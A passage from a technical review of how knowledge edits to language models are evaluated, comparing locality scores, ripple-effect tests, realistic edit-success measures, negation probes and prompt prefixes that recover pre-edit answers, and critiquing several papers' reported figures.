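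Dutta and colleagues argue more generally that adding zero-mean noise to the log-probabilities of the tokens in a long text leaves their average unchanged, whatever the size of the noise. The quality of generated text still gets worse as the noise grows. When they plotted the differences in log-probability between original and quantised models on a text from Wikipedia, the differences looked like symmetric noise for four kinds of quantisation. They consider the noise a good analogy for compression but leave open whether it is an accurate description.

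The argument depends on where the noise enters. Zero-mean noise in the logits makes perplexity worse on average, while zero-mean noise in the final log-probabilities does not change it. Suppose that two tokens are equally likely and that noise raises or lowers the logit of the one in the text by 1, with equal chances. That token's probability becomes 0.73 or 0.27, so the average of $-\ln p$ rises from 0.69 to 0.81, and perplexity rises from 2 to about 2.26.

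Whether changes cancel also depends on the text. On text sampled from the original model, the expected rise in log-perplexity equals the KL divergence from the original distribution to the altered one, averaged over the positions in the text. This can't be negative, so changes can't cancel in expectation. People write ordinary test text, and their word choices differ from the model's, so an altered model can gain on some tokens what it loses on others.

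Perplexity also dilutes local changes. If the probability of one token in a 100,000-token text falls from 0.9 to 0.001, the average log-probability drops by 0.00007, which raises a perplexity of 10 to 10.0007.

Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LocFT-BF, a fine-tuning method that changes a single matrix. The average score on five general benchmarks went from 62.11 to 62.10, while locality on unrelated prompts dropped from 100 to 51.24. Because the benchmarks and the locality test use different questions, the steady average has several possible explanations. Gains may have offset losses on the benchmarks, the benchmarks may have contained few affected questions, or their scoring may have missed changes in probability. The formulas allow all three but don't show how often each occurs in practice. Finding out requires item-by-item records from before and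 after a change.

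## Experiments on inputs that an edit should leave alone

Only experiments can show how often an edit disturbs answers outside its scope. Researchers are well placed to run them because they have the model from before and after the edit and know that nothing else has changed. If both versions get the same prompt and choose their answers without randomness, any difference between their answers comes from the edit. The hard part is finding prompts that bring out the differences and scores that detect them.

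### Mentioning the edited subject

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt first mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". It also gave higher scores to words related to Rome, such as "Vatican". The standard CounterFact test misses both effects because its neighbourhood prompts don't name the edited subject and its score compares only the old answer with the new one.

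In CounterFact+, a statement of the edited fact precedes each neighbourhood prompt. One prompt reads "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The edit changed Darrieux's language from French to English, but the model should still answer "French" for Montesquieu.

ROME's formula suggests why such prompts are harder. In an ordinary question about Montesquieu, the overlap between his key and Darrieux's determines how much of the change reaches the answer. When the prompt also contains Darrieux's name, the edited layer produces the full change at that name, and attention can carry it to the next sentence.

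The table shows the percentage of prompts on which GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, assigned a higher probability to the true answer than to the inserted one after a single edit.

| Model | Standard prompts | With the edit in front | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83 | 63 | 20 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 | 25 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 | 42 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 | 46 |

On the standard prompts, fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT all stay within four points of the unedited model, and MEMIT does best. When the edited statement is placed before the prompt, fine-tuning does best, and with ROME the true answer remains more likely than the edited one in only a third of cases.

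The unedited model also lost 20 points, so editing does not explain the whole drop. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suspect that recency bias, a tendency to favour words that have just appeared, caused this loss. Subtracting those 20 points leaves drops of 26 points for ROME, 22 for MEMIT and 5 for fine-tuning. This correction is rough because it assumes that the added sentence influences the edited and unedited models equally. That may not be true, since the sentence contradicts what the unedited model would say about Darrieux but agrees with what the edited model would say.

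They also measured the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token distributions. Adding the edit statement to the prompt multiplied this divergence by about 5 for ROME, 11 for MEMIT and 1.6 for fine-tuning. Only these ratios are usable, because the published divergences are too small. The published mean for ROME on the longer prompts is 0.000018, yet the average probability gap between the two answers moved from 0.11 in favour of the true one to 0.12 in favour of the inserted one. A shift of that size requires a mean of at least 0.026 by Pinsker's inequality, a standard lower bound on KL divergence. The published values may be averages over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary instead of sums, as the definition requires.

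### What an unedited model scores

A model that nobody has edited can evidently score low on a locality test. To check the usual tests, Liu and colleagues gave the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 locality prompts each from zsRE and CounterFact, and had a second model, GPT-5 nano, judge whether its answers agreed with the recorded ones. They agreed on about 33 percent of the zsRE prompts and 51 percent of the CounterFact prompts, so about two thirds of the zsRE locality test concerns facts that the model did not reproduce even before editing.

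The usual zsRE score barely distinguishes facts the model had learned from facts it hadn't. The unedited model scored 40.6 percent on the first group and 37.6 percent on the second. The score is token accuracy under teacher forcing, which is the share of the recorded answer's tokens that the model ranks first, each given the tokens before it. Liu and colleagues explain that a model can often continue an answer without the question. For example, "Institute of Technology" is a likely continuation of "Massachusetts" no matter whose employer the question is about.

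A stricter score, which requires the model to produce exactly the recorded string, has the opposite fault of marking correct answers wrong. The model gets 0.5 percent on the zsRE facts it knows, because it words its answers differently.

On CounterFact, the true answer ranked above the alternative for 97.6 percent of the known facts and 81.2 percent of the unknown ones. Liu and colleagues again attribute this to biases that don't depend on the question. Partial knowledge could also contribute. A model might be unable to name Mike's employer but still associate him with Chicago, and so rank the Illinois Institute of Technology above MIT.

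Liu and colleagues conclude that the standard of comparison should be the model's own earlier output. For a prompt $q$ outside the edit scope, they define the damage as

$$d\big(f_\theta(q),\, f_{\theta'}(q)\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ and $f_{\theta'}$ are the model before and after the edit and $d$ is some measure of difference. The unedited model then has zero damage by construction. Changes from one wrong answer to another count, and nobody has to write an answer key. The idea is older than their paper. The training of MEND already penalised changes in the next-token distribution, and CounterFact+ came with a divergence score. What Liu and colleagues add is a test of how much the choice of score matters.

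### Two thousand edits at once

The experiments used ten methods to edit Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With each method, they made 2,000 edits from CounterFact and then, starting again from the unedited model, 2,000 from zsRE. Each set of 2,000 went into a single batch because, in a sequence, each edit would have altered the keys for the next, making it harder to relate protection to damage.

After MEMIT's CounterFact edits, the most likely next token was the same as before on 76.8 percent of the prompts, although the usual comparison score fell only from 89.3 to 87.7. On zsRE, the most likely next token stayed the same on 46.0 percent of the unrelated questions, even though token accuracy rose from 38.6 to 43.3.

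The table shows six of the ten methods. PMET and AdaEdit are locate-then-edit methods like MEMIT, and RLEdit uses a hyper-network. "Same token" is the percentage of prompts on which the most likely next token did not change.

| Method | CounterFact: comparison score | CounterFact: same token | zsRE: token accuracy | zsRE: same token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3 | 100 | 38.6 | 100 |
| MEMIT | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.3 | 46.0 |
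| AlphaEdit | 87.2 | 71.2 | 45.3 | 32.6 |
| AdaEdit | 84.1 | 62.4 | 48.0 | 13.8 |
| PMET | 83.9 | 61.2 | 47.8 | 13.1 |
| WISE | 83.4 | 97.7 | 39.3 | 53.1 |
| RLEdit | 49.2 | 2.6 | 36.7 | 1.7 |

AdaEdit and PMET were the best of all ten methods at preserving unrelated answers, as measured by token accuracy on zsRE, but their agreement with the original model was less than a third of MEMIT's. AlphaEdit's usual scores were close to MEMIT's, half a point lower on CounterFact and two points higher on zsRE, but it changed the most likely token more often than MEMIT did on both datasets.

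WISE is an exception that counts against the new measure. It kept the same most likely token on 97.7 percent of the CounterFact prompts, but its comparison score fell by almost six points. This can happen when both candidate answers are improbable, because their order can change without affecting the most likely token. Top-token agreement does not detect this change.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether each score ranks the methods consistently across the two datasets. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair of methods, −1 if they disagree on every pair and about 0 if they are unrelated. The old scores averaged 0.10, so the two rankings were almost unrelated. The new measures averaged 0.82, and the scores for edit success and generalisation averaged 0.93. The new measures were also more consistent than the old scores on GPT-2 XL (0.62 against 0.11)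 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (0.72 against −0.18).

These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast. One of the two old rankings sets the CounterFact comparison against zsRE token accuracy, which is a different measure, so some disagreement is expected. Exact match, which works on both datasets, reached 0.28 on Llama-3. Four of the ten methods were also within 0.1 points of each other in token agreement on CounterFact, so their order means little. Consistent rankings also don't show that a measure ranks the methods correctly.

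### Weaker and stronger protection

In a more direct test, Liu and colleagues deliberately varied the damage by running MEMIT with five values of the protection weight $\lambda$, from 150 to 1.5 million (15,000 is typical). For each value, they measured the disturbance $\|\Delta k\|$ of a layer's output for sampled keys. In the first edited layer, the mean disturbance with CounterFact edits was about 2,900 times larger at the weakest protection than at the strongest.

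| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Strongest protection | Typical setting | Weakest protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact: comparison score | 89.7 | 87.7 | 87.1 |
| CounterFact: same token | 95.4 | 76.8 | 74.1 |
| zsRE: token accuracy | 39.4 | 43.4 | 42.9 |
| zsRE: same token | 82.6 | 43.6 | 29.4 |

On CounterFact, ranking the settings by the comparison score gave nearly the right order (a tau of 0.87), but the score varied by only 2.6 points across the sweep. A developer who looked only at that score would see little reason to prefer strong protection.

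On zsRE, both old scores tended to rise as the disturbance grew, when they should have fallen. The paper's summary makes the scores look better than they were because it reports their correlations with the disturbance as absolute values, 0.60 and 0.73.

The comparison score did better on other models. Between no edit and the weakest protection, it fell from 77.8 to 68.4 on GPT-2 XL and from 85.8 to 68.5 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.97 and 1.00. Its near-flat response on Llama-3 is therefore not general, although token agreement still fell much further on both models. The case against token accuracy on zsRE is stronger. Qwen scored 38.6 before any edit and 39.1 after edits with $\lambda$ at 1,500, even though its most likely next token stayed the same on only 5.6 percent of the questions.

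### Changed tokens and changed facts

Both new measures, KL divergence and top-k overlap, cover only the start of the answer, where a changed token does not always mean a changed fact. Suppose the original model answers the question about *Hacksaw Ridge* with "The father was played by Hugo Weaving". If the edited model answers "Hugo Weaving", the first token has changed but the fact has not. If it instead answers "The father was played by" followed by another actor's name, the first token is the same even though the fact has changed.

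Liu and colleagues' results suggest that changes of the first kind were common on zsRE. The unedited model gave exactly the recorded answer to 0.2 percent of the locality questions, compared with 5.1 percent after MEMIT's edits and 10.0 percent after AdaEdit's. The 2,000 edits were on other subjects, so they are unlikely to have taught the model these facts. More likely, they made the model more inclined to give bare answers, because each edit placed one directly after a question. This would raise token accuracy and lower first-token agreement, and both happened.

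An agreement of 46.0 percent doesn't mean that the model lost more than half of its unrelated knowledge, because a changed answer may differ only in style, though that is still a change in behaviour that no one asked for. The CounterFact figure is easier to interpret because its prompts are unfinished sentences, which leave less room for the model to begin its answer differently. But the model's original answer disagreed with the recorded fact on about half of these prompts, so some of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

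Another weakness of the sweep is that its reference measure, the disturbance at sampled keys, is the quantity that MEMIT's objective keeps small. The perfect correlation on Llama-3 shows that the new measures track how a change inside the model affects its output, but not that they track lost facts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of protection does not uniquely determine locality. The disturbance is also averaged over sampled text, so a low average can hide a large disturbance at rare keys.

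Small differences between methods also deserve little weight, because MEMIT's token agreement on zsRE is 46.0 percent in the comparison of methods but 43.6 percent in the sweep, apparently at the same setting. None of this justifies relying on the old scores, since gaps as large as the one between MEMIT's 46 percent and PMET's 13 percent far exceed such variation.

### Where the changed answers go

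If an edit spills over to Mike, we would expect the edited model to give MIT as his employer too. The CounterFact comparison checks for this error, and Jeong and colleagues measured how often it happens.

KLOD's developers made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning and compared the model's top token before and after, at every position of the recorded answer to each locality prompt. They classified a change as a jump to the edited answer if the new top token was part of the new answer from that locality prompt's own edit, and as an "other change" if it was not. They did this for KLOD and for a simpler variant that stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches 0.85 but has no terms to preserve the rest of the distribution.

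| Edits and method | All changes (%) | Jumps to the edited answer | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, simple variant | 97.98 | 18.95 | 79.03 |
| CounterFact, full KLOD | 55.25 | 12.02 | 43.23 |
| zsRE, simple variant | 49.07 | 0.09 | 48.97 |
| zsRE, full KLOD | 13.53 | 0.05 | 13.48 |

In about a fifth of the changes on CounterFact, the model switched to the edited answer, but this almost never happened on zsRE. The difference makes sense because a CounterFact neighbourhood prompt asks for the same kind of fact as its edit, while a zsRE locality question is about something unrelated. A test that checks only for the edited answer would therefore miss most of the changes on either dataset.

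The split does not fully show where the other changes came from, because Jeong and colleagues match each locality prompt only with its own edit. If Mike's employer changes to Stanford because one of the other 2,999 edits gave somebody else that employer, the change counts as "other". Some of the 79 points could therefore be spillover from other edits, and the rest may be closer to noise.

KLOD's preservation terms reduced both kinds of change, which suggests that they do more than block the edited answer. They also keep the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens near their original values. When Jeong and colleagues let the new answer's probability rise to almost 1 instead of 0.85, success on CounterFact rephrasings increased from 47.4 to 62.4 percent, but locality fell from 44.8 to 19.5. The stronger edit affected more inputs, including ones it should have left alone. The overlap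 of keys predicts a similar pattern for ROME, although KLOD computes its updates differently.

Locality also fell as the number of edits grew. In a run on zsRE that went up to 150,000 edits, KLOD's locality fell from over 85 to around 60. LocFT-BF, the plain fine-tuning method it builds on, fell from 51 to near 30.

### Whole answers and other models

Comparing complete answers avoids the difficulty with the first token. In *ALOE*, Li, Xu and Xu (2026) count a locality prompt as preserved if the edited and unedited models generate the same answer once the form of the answers is normalised. They tested their own editor and five others on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with 839 edits from CounterFact, 1,301 from zsRE and 1,266 from KnowEdit, a benchmark covering several domains. They averaged every score over three runs.

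The same editor gave very different results on different models. AlphaEdit left 84 percent of the answers to CounterFact locality prompts unchanged on Llama-2, but only 33 percent on Llama-3.1. On zsRE the figures were 100 and 53 percent. ROME lost nearly all its edits on the two Llama models. On Qwen3 it kept them, and they carried over to many rephrasings, but at most 20 percent of the answers to unrelated prompts stayed the same. A locality score from one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even when the two are about the same size and one succeeded the other.

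The results also depend on the experimental set-up. For AlphaEdit and CounterFact edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues found that the top token stayed the same on 71.2 percent of the prompts, while Jeong and colleagues found a locality of 15.8. The two measures should give similar results on CounterFact, where most answers are a single token. But Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits in one batch, while Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 in successive batches of 100, and AlphaEdit's settings may also have differed. Successive batches are closer to how someone would maintain a model over time, so the single-batch figures may be optimistic for that use.

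Li and colleagues report a locality between 98 and 100 percent for ALOE on all three models and all three benchmarks. ALOE attaches a gate to each edit inside one layer of the model. The gate opens only if the layer's input resembles the edited request and is exactly zero otherwise, a cut-off that ROME lacks. Training uses rephrasings of the request as examples that should open the gate, and questions about the same subject's other properties as examples that should not. Without the step that calibrates the gates, locality fell by 96.5 points.

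But the gates also stay shut for most rephrasings. On a sample of 256 CounterFact cases, the mean gate opening was 0.860 for the original requests and 0.057 for rephrasings. Across the benchmarks, ALOE answered only 22 to 47 percent of rephrasings correctly. Some of its high locality therefore comes from edits that apply to little beyond the original wording.

The same sample shows how an average can mislead about individual prompts. The internal states on locality prompts moved by 11.5 percent on average, but the median was zero. They did not move at all on at least half of the prompts, and moved much more than the average on a minority.

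Exact comparison of whole answers also has drawbacks. It counts a harmless rewording as damage. When two tokens are nearly tied early in a reply, a small shift in their probabilities can change which one is chosen and so change the rest of the reply, so longer answers will match less often. Exact comparison also misses changes in probabilities that leave the generated answer the same.

### Facts the model had right

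None of these measures separates lost knowledge from other changes. To do that, a test has to compare the edited model with both the earlier model and the answer key. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, counted a fact as damaged only if the model got it right before the edit and wrong afterwards. They used RippleEdits, a benchmark that pairs each edit with related facts, only some of which should change. For instance, if an athlete moves to a new team, his nationality should stay the same.

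Averaged over five editing methods on GPT-J, 64.7 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same were damaged in this sense. AlphaEdit damaged the most, at 71.2 percent, although its projection is supposed to protect old knowledge. The rate is so high partly because many of these facts concern the edited subject itself, so their keys nearly coincide with the edited one. These figures measure damage in the immediate surroundings of an edit and are little guide to its effect on a random question.

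Edits also did more damage to facts whose keys were closer to the edited one, and to facts in densely packed neighbourhoods. Huang and colleagues note that this is a correlation, since they grouped naturally occurring facts and didn't vary the distance themselves, but it agrees with the theory that an edit spreads through overlapping keys.

Developers of new editing methods have only partly acted on the argument against answer keys. Huang and colleagues report KL divergence and top-k overlap in an appendix, but their main results for CounterFact and zsRE still use the usual scores. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) defines locality as an unchanged response, so it also uses the model before editing as the standard. *HiEdit* (2026) keeps the older CounterFact practice of comparing the probabilities of different answers. Locality figures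 from different papers are therefore often not comparable, even when they share a name and a dataset.

### The earlier model as the standard

The right way to test whether an edit changed anything it should have left alone is to compare the edited model's answers with the original model's. Scoring against an answer key misses changes from one wrong answer to another, and newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones in the total score. However, comparing the two models doesn't show whether a change matters. If an edit happens to correct the model's false answer about a neighbouring subject's birthplace, the comparison counts the correction as damage.

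Liu and colleagues had a second model judge whether the unedited model's answers agreed with the dataset. A better experiment could easily use the same judge to decide whether the model's answers before and after an edit state the same fact. This would separate changes of style from changes of content, though the judge's errors would need checking against human readers.

It is uncertain how far these results carry over to larger models. The models tested had between 355 million and 8 billion weights, and most of the large losses followed hundreds or thousands of edits. Hu and colleagues found that keys overlap less in larger models of the same family, which would favour better locality, but none of these studies tested an edit on a frontier model. The failure of the scores generalises more easily, because a comparison of two candidate answers ignores every other answer, however large the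 model is.

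## Experiments on inputs that an edit should change

An edit can also fail on some of the inputs it should change, even when the average result indicates success. The model may still give the old answer to some questions, or give the new answer where it makes no sense. For example, after an edit that changes Watts Humphrey's employer to MIT, the model may name MIT as his employer but still say that he works in Illinois.

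### Consequences of an edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, the first large test to cover many kinds of consequences of an edit. It contains 5,000 edits and draws on Wikidata, a public database of facts. Some edits insert facts that Wikidata gained only recently, to imitate an out-of-date model. Others replace a true fact with a false one of the same type, such as changing the capital of France from Paris to London. The test questions stay within two steps of the edited fact.

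One of the edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Kind of test | What it asks about | Wanted after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Siblings of Nicholas Carminowe | Now include Prince |
| Compositionality I | Professions of Prince's siblings | Now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | Now include Carminowe |
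| Subject aliasing | Siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | Now include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Prince's other siblings | Still include Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | Unchanged |

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the edited fact but did poorly on most of the six criteria. Larger models did better on the consequences of an edit, and edits to frequently mentioned entities led to more logical errors. Such entities tend to have more facts that depend on the edited one. An edit that moves Rome to France, for instance, should also change the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in the city.

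The much simpler method of putting the new fact in the prompt and leaving the weights unchanged got the best scores, though it too left ample room for improvement. ROME's formula suggests one reason. A weight edit takes effect where the edited layer receives the key for "Prince", but a question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't mention that name. A fact in the prompt is available to the model whatever words the question uses.

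RippleEdits scores are hard to compare because the benchmark tests an edit's consequences only if the edit passes an initial check. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the benchmark to 100 edits under several conditions, and the number that passed ranged from 18 to 99. An editor whose 18 easiest edits are the only ones to pass is scored on the consequences of those 18 alone, so it could outrank an editor with 99 passing edits.

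### Answers generated without help

An edit may fail even on the question it was meant to correct when the model answers under ordinary conditions. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and used edits to correct those a model got wrong. They tested six methods on three models, applying each edit to the original model. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the edits succeeded on an average of 38.5 percent of the questions, compared with about 96 percent in the usual tests.

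The new questions explain little of the gap, because the same change in scoring lowered edit success, averaged over all models and methods, from 95.6 to 43.8 percent on zsRE and from 96.5 to 55.7 percent on CounterFact. Methods also varied widely around the 38.5 percent average. GRACE reached only 1.2 percent and WISE 21.6 percent, while the other four averaged 52.0 percent.

The realistic test differs from the usual one in four ways. It puts a task instruction before the question. The model generates every token itself, without teacher forcing. It continues until it reaches a natural stopping point, while the usual test cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one. GPT-4o-mini then judges the answer, while the usual test counts matching tokens.

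Yang and colleagues compared these settings on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 questions. Their results, placed in order, show the full drop in edit success (in percent). FT-M is a fine-tuning method.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| With a task instruction | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| ... and no teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
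| ... and a judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| ... and a natural stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

For every method except GRACE, the cut-off matters more than teacher forcing, although the paper's summary puts more emphasis on teacher forcing. Removing teacher forcing lowers MEMIT's score by 12.1 points, and then removing the cut-off lowers it by another 17.5. The size of each drop depends on which is removed first. Without a task instruction, ROME loses only 1.8 points when it generates its own tokens, while FT-M drops from 100 to 20.2 percent when its answers are not cut off.

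After an edit that supplies Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the physics Nobel Prize, the model gives his name and then keeps repeating it. In another case, it gives the intended "April 1st" and continues "ends at noon on April 2nd". Both replies are bad, but both contain the intended answer, so the final score counts failures to stop together with failed edits. Testing questions that the unedited model answers correctly with the same stopping rule would show how much of the loss comes from editing.

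GRACE fails for a different reason. Putting a task instruction in front of the question probably changes the input's internal representation so much that it no longer matches the one in GRACE's codebook.

Successive edits do far worse. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, average success in the realistic test was 9.3 percent. Yang and colleagues say this average excludes FT-M, but in their results it includes FT-M, and the average without it is about 3 percent. In a smaller run with MEMIT, the first batch of 20 edits initially worked well but lost much of its success as four more batches were added. This would be expected if later edits disturb the keys of earlier ones.

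### Negated prompts and true-or-false questions

Even an answer that the model generates by itself may come from a crude association between a name and a word. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested for this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025, separate from the 2026 study of locality scores). They changed Danielle Darrieux's language from French to English and then had the model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The edited model should avoid "English" here, but it often gave that answer.

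The experiments tested nine locate-then-edit methods with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. A reversed version inserted "is not English" and then used the ordinary prompt. In a further test, the edited model was asked whether the statement "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false.

The table gives the results for MEMIT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first three columns of figures show how often the model completed the prompt with exactly the new answer, in percent. The last shows how often it accepted the new fact as true.

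| Dataset | Edit "is", prompt "is" | Edit "is", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is" | Accepted as true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 93.4 | 72.2 | 74.4 | 37.3 |
| zsRE | 96.5 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 48.8 |
| WikiCounterFact | 58.0 | 14.8 | 39.4 | 13.6 |
| MQuAKE | 69.9 | 45.6 | 43.9 | 14.9 |

The other methods behaved similarly on CounterFact, giving the new answer to 52 to 75 percent of the negated prompts. On WikiCounterFact, no method on Qwen gave the new answer to more than 14.8 percent of them. Liu and colleagues' claim that all nine methods collapse entirely on all four datasets is therefore too strong for WikiCounterFact.

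The usual comparison of two candidate answers barely detects the problem. By that measure, MEMIT's new answer beat the old one on 98.0 percent of the ordinary CounterFact prompts and 95.7 percent of the negated ones.

### Why a shortcut passes the standard test

Suppose that an edit does nothing except raise the score of "English" by a fixed amount $b$ whenever "Danielle Darrieux" appears in the prompt. Let $m(x)$ be the lead of "English" over its strongest rival on prompt $x$ before the edit, which is negative if the rival is ahead. After the edit, "English" comes out on top whenever

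$$m(x) + b > 0$$

The edited prompt and its rephrasings all contain the name, and "English" is the right answer to all of them. A large enough $b$ therefore gives perfect scores for edit success and generalisation. If $m(x)$ is about the same after "is not", the model also answers "English" there, which is wrong. The correct answer to the true-or-false question is "true", and this edit does not raise the score of that word. Edits fail on consequences in the same way, because raising the score of "MIT" does not raise the score of "Massachusetts".

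Locate-then-edit methods make such a shortcut easy to learn. The key they use doesn't depend on the words after the name, so it is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. The word "not" can still affect later layers, but the search for the new value only rewards "English" after the edited prompt, and no term penalises "English" after the negated prompt. Liu and colleagues compare this to an adversarial attack, in which a small, meaningless change to a picture of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon.

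On WikiCounterFact, however, adding "not" cut the rate of new answers from 58.0 to 14.8 percent. The words after the name evidently had a large influence there, so a pure shortcut does not explain all of the results.

### Contexts that bring the old answer back

An edit can succeed on the bare prompt but fail when other text comes before that prompt. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls this superficial editing. In one example, ROME changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump", but it returns to "Joe Biden" if the prompt begins with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

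The experiments used three kinds of context: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question that names the old answer. The table shows how often, in percent, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the old answer again after CounterFact edits. Without the added context, all three methods had an edit success of 100 percent.

| Context | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
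|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia summary | 55.0 | 52.8 | 72.5 |
| Old answer repeated | 61.7 | 40.2 | 68.2 |
| Question naming the old answer | 38.4 | 37.2 | 34.5 |

Xie and colleagues kept only the prompts that had already brought back the old answer after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, so these percentages are not the rates a user would see. They did not use AlphaEdit to select prompts, so its results do show that prompts that bring back the old answer after an edit with one method often do so with another.

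To find where the old answer comes from, they copied internal states from a run with the added context into a run without it. Changing the states at the subject's name in the early layers weakened the new answer but did little to strengthen the old one. The old answer gained its lead in later layers, at the last token of the prompt, where certain attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) contributed it. Switching off these heads in the model edited by ROME lowered the average probability of the old answer from 57.2 to 35.6 percent and raised that of the new one from 16.5 to 20.7 percent, so the heads are only part of the cause.

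Xie and colleagues conclude that the heads hold the original knowledge. A simpler explanation for at least part of the effect is that the heads may be copying the old answer from the prompt, since all three contexts mention it. Prompts also sway unedited models, as the 20-point loss of unedited GPT-J on CounterFact+ showed. A context that names a third answer, neither old nor new, would help to separate the two explanations. If the model adopted the third answer just as readily, the effect would not be specific to the old fact.

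### A learned prompt that recovers old answers

MEMENTO avoids this problem because its prompt does not contain the answers it has to recover. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a single prefix on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others. Other researchers have reversed edits by changing the weights, but MEMENTO changes only the input.

In its continuous form, the prefix is 16 vectors given to the model as if they were word embeddings. Training raises the probability of the old answers, favours them over the new ones and moves the edited model's next-token distribution closer to the original model's. A penalty limits changes on unrelated text. With the prefix, the edited model's top prediction matched the original model's on 80.07 percent of the held-out facts across GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five editing methods, including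 MEMIT and AlphaEdit. A prefix trained on edits by one method also recovered between 74 and 83 percent of the original answers after edits by other methods.

Ordinary users can't enter arbitrary vectors, so Baser and colleagues also searched for a prefix made of text. It recovered 49.0 percent on average, and between 43 and 56 percent for each combination of model and method. Anyone could type the finished prefix into a standard interface, but the search for it uses gradients from the edited model and a list of facts with their old and new answers.

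ROME and MEMIT add to the old association without erasing it, so a prefix may recover the old fact by weakening what they add. Text before the subject's name changes the key $k$, and if the new key overlaps little with the edited one, the edit's contribution $\Delta k$ is small. The prefix reduced the size of $\Delta k$ summed over MEMIT's edited layers by 82 percent in GPT-2 XL, 87 percent in GPT-J and 64 percent in Llama-3. But the reductions were similar for facts that the prefix failed to recover, so a smaller contribution from the edit cannot be the whole explanation.

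The same prefixes also improved factual recall in unedited models, from 35.8 to 55.1 percent on average as scored by a judge model. Some of the recovery may therefore come from a general push towards well-known facts rather than from anything specific to edits. Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an answer does not prove that the old fact survives intact in a particular place inside the model. Their results do show that a suitable prompt can recover most of the old answers even after an edit with a success rate of 85 to 97 percent.

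### Whether the edit or the model is at fault

Defenders of model editing can reply that some of these tests require reasoning that the model could not do even before the edit. If a model cannot work out the state from the employer, even a perfect edit will not make it answer "Massachusetts". Liu and colleagues kept their prompts short and simple because a model's ability to chain several facts together could distort such tests.

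Negation raises the same difficulty. Before the edit, the model may well have completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". If so, a model that fully absorbed the new fact but handles negation poorly would be expected to answer "English" after the edit. Liu and colleagues give no score for the unedited model on negated prompts, so their results could reflect either a shallow edit or a model that is poor at negation.

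As a partial control, the true-or-false test leaves out statements that the unedited model called neither "true" nor "false", and statements that the model called true both before and after the edit. It does not check whether the unedited model calls the original facts true, such as the fact that Darrieux's mother tongue is French. Such a check would be useful because the results vary a lot between models. After CounterFact edits with MEMIT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct called 64.6 percent of the new facts true and Qwen only 37.3 percent, although edit success was above 93 percent on both.

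The in-context baseline in RippleEdits is a better control for reasoning. The same model answers the same question, but with the new fact in its prompt rather than edited into its weights. If it answers correctly, it evidently has the other facts and the reasoning that the question requires, so a weight edit that fails on that question fails because of the edit. If both methods fail, the model may lack those facts or that reasoning. The comparison has to be made question by question, because average scores can cover different sets of edits.

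Missing background knowledge is easier to reduce. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) mainly tests edits to popular entities, because models are more likely to know the related facts. This choice does not control for reasoning, and it may make the test harder, because Cohen and colleagues found more logical errors after edits to frequent entities.

The defenders' reply is weaker against the results of Yang and colleagues, whose test repeats the question that the edit was meant to correct, so the model has nothing to infer. Adding task instructions usually improves the original Llama-3-8B's answers, but it lowered the success of all five editing methods tested on that model. The reply is also weak against MEMENTO, which uses the original model's prediction as its standard of comparison.

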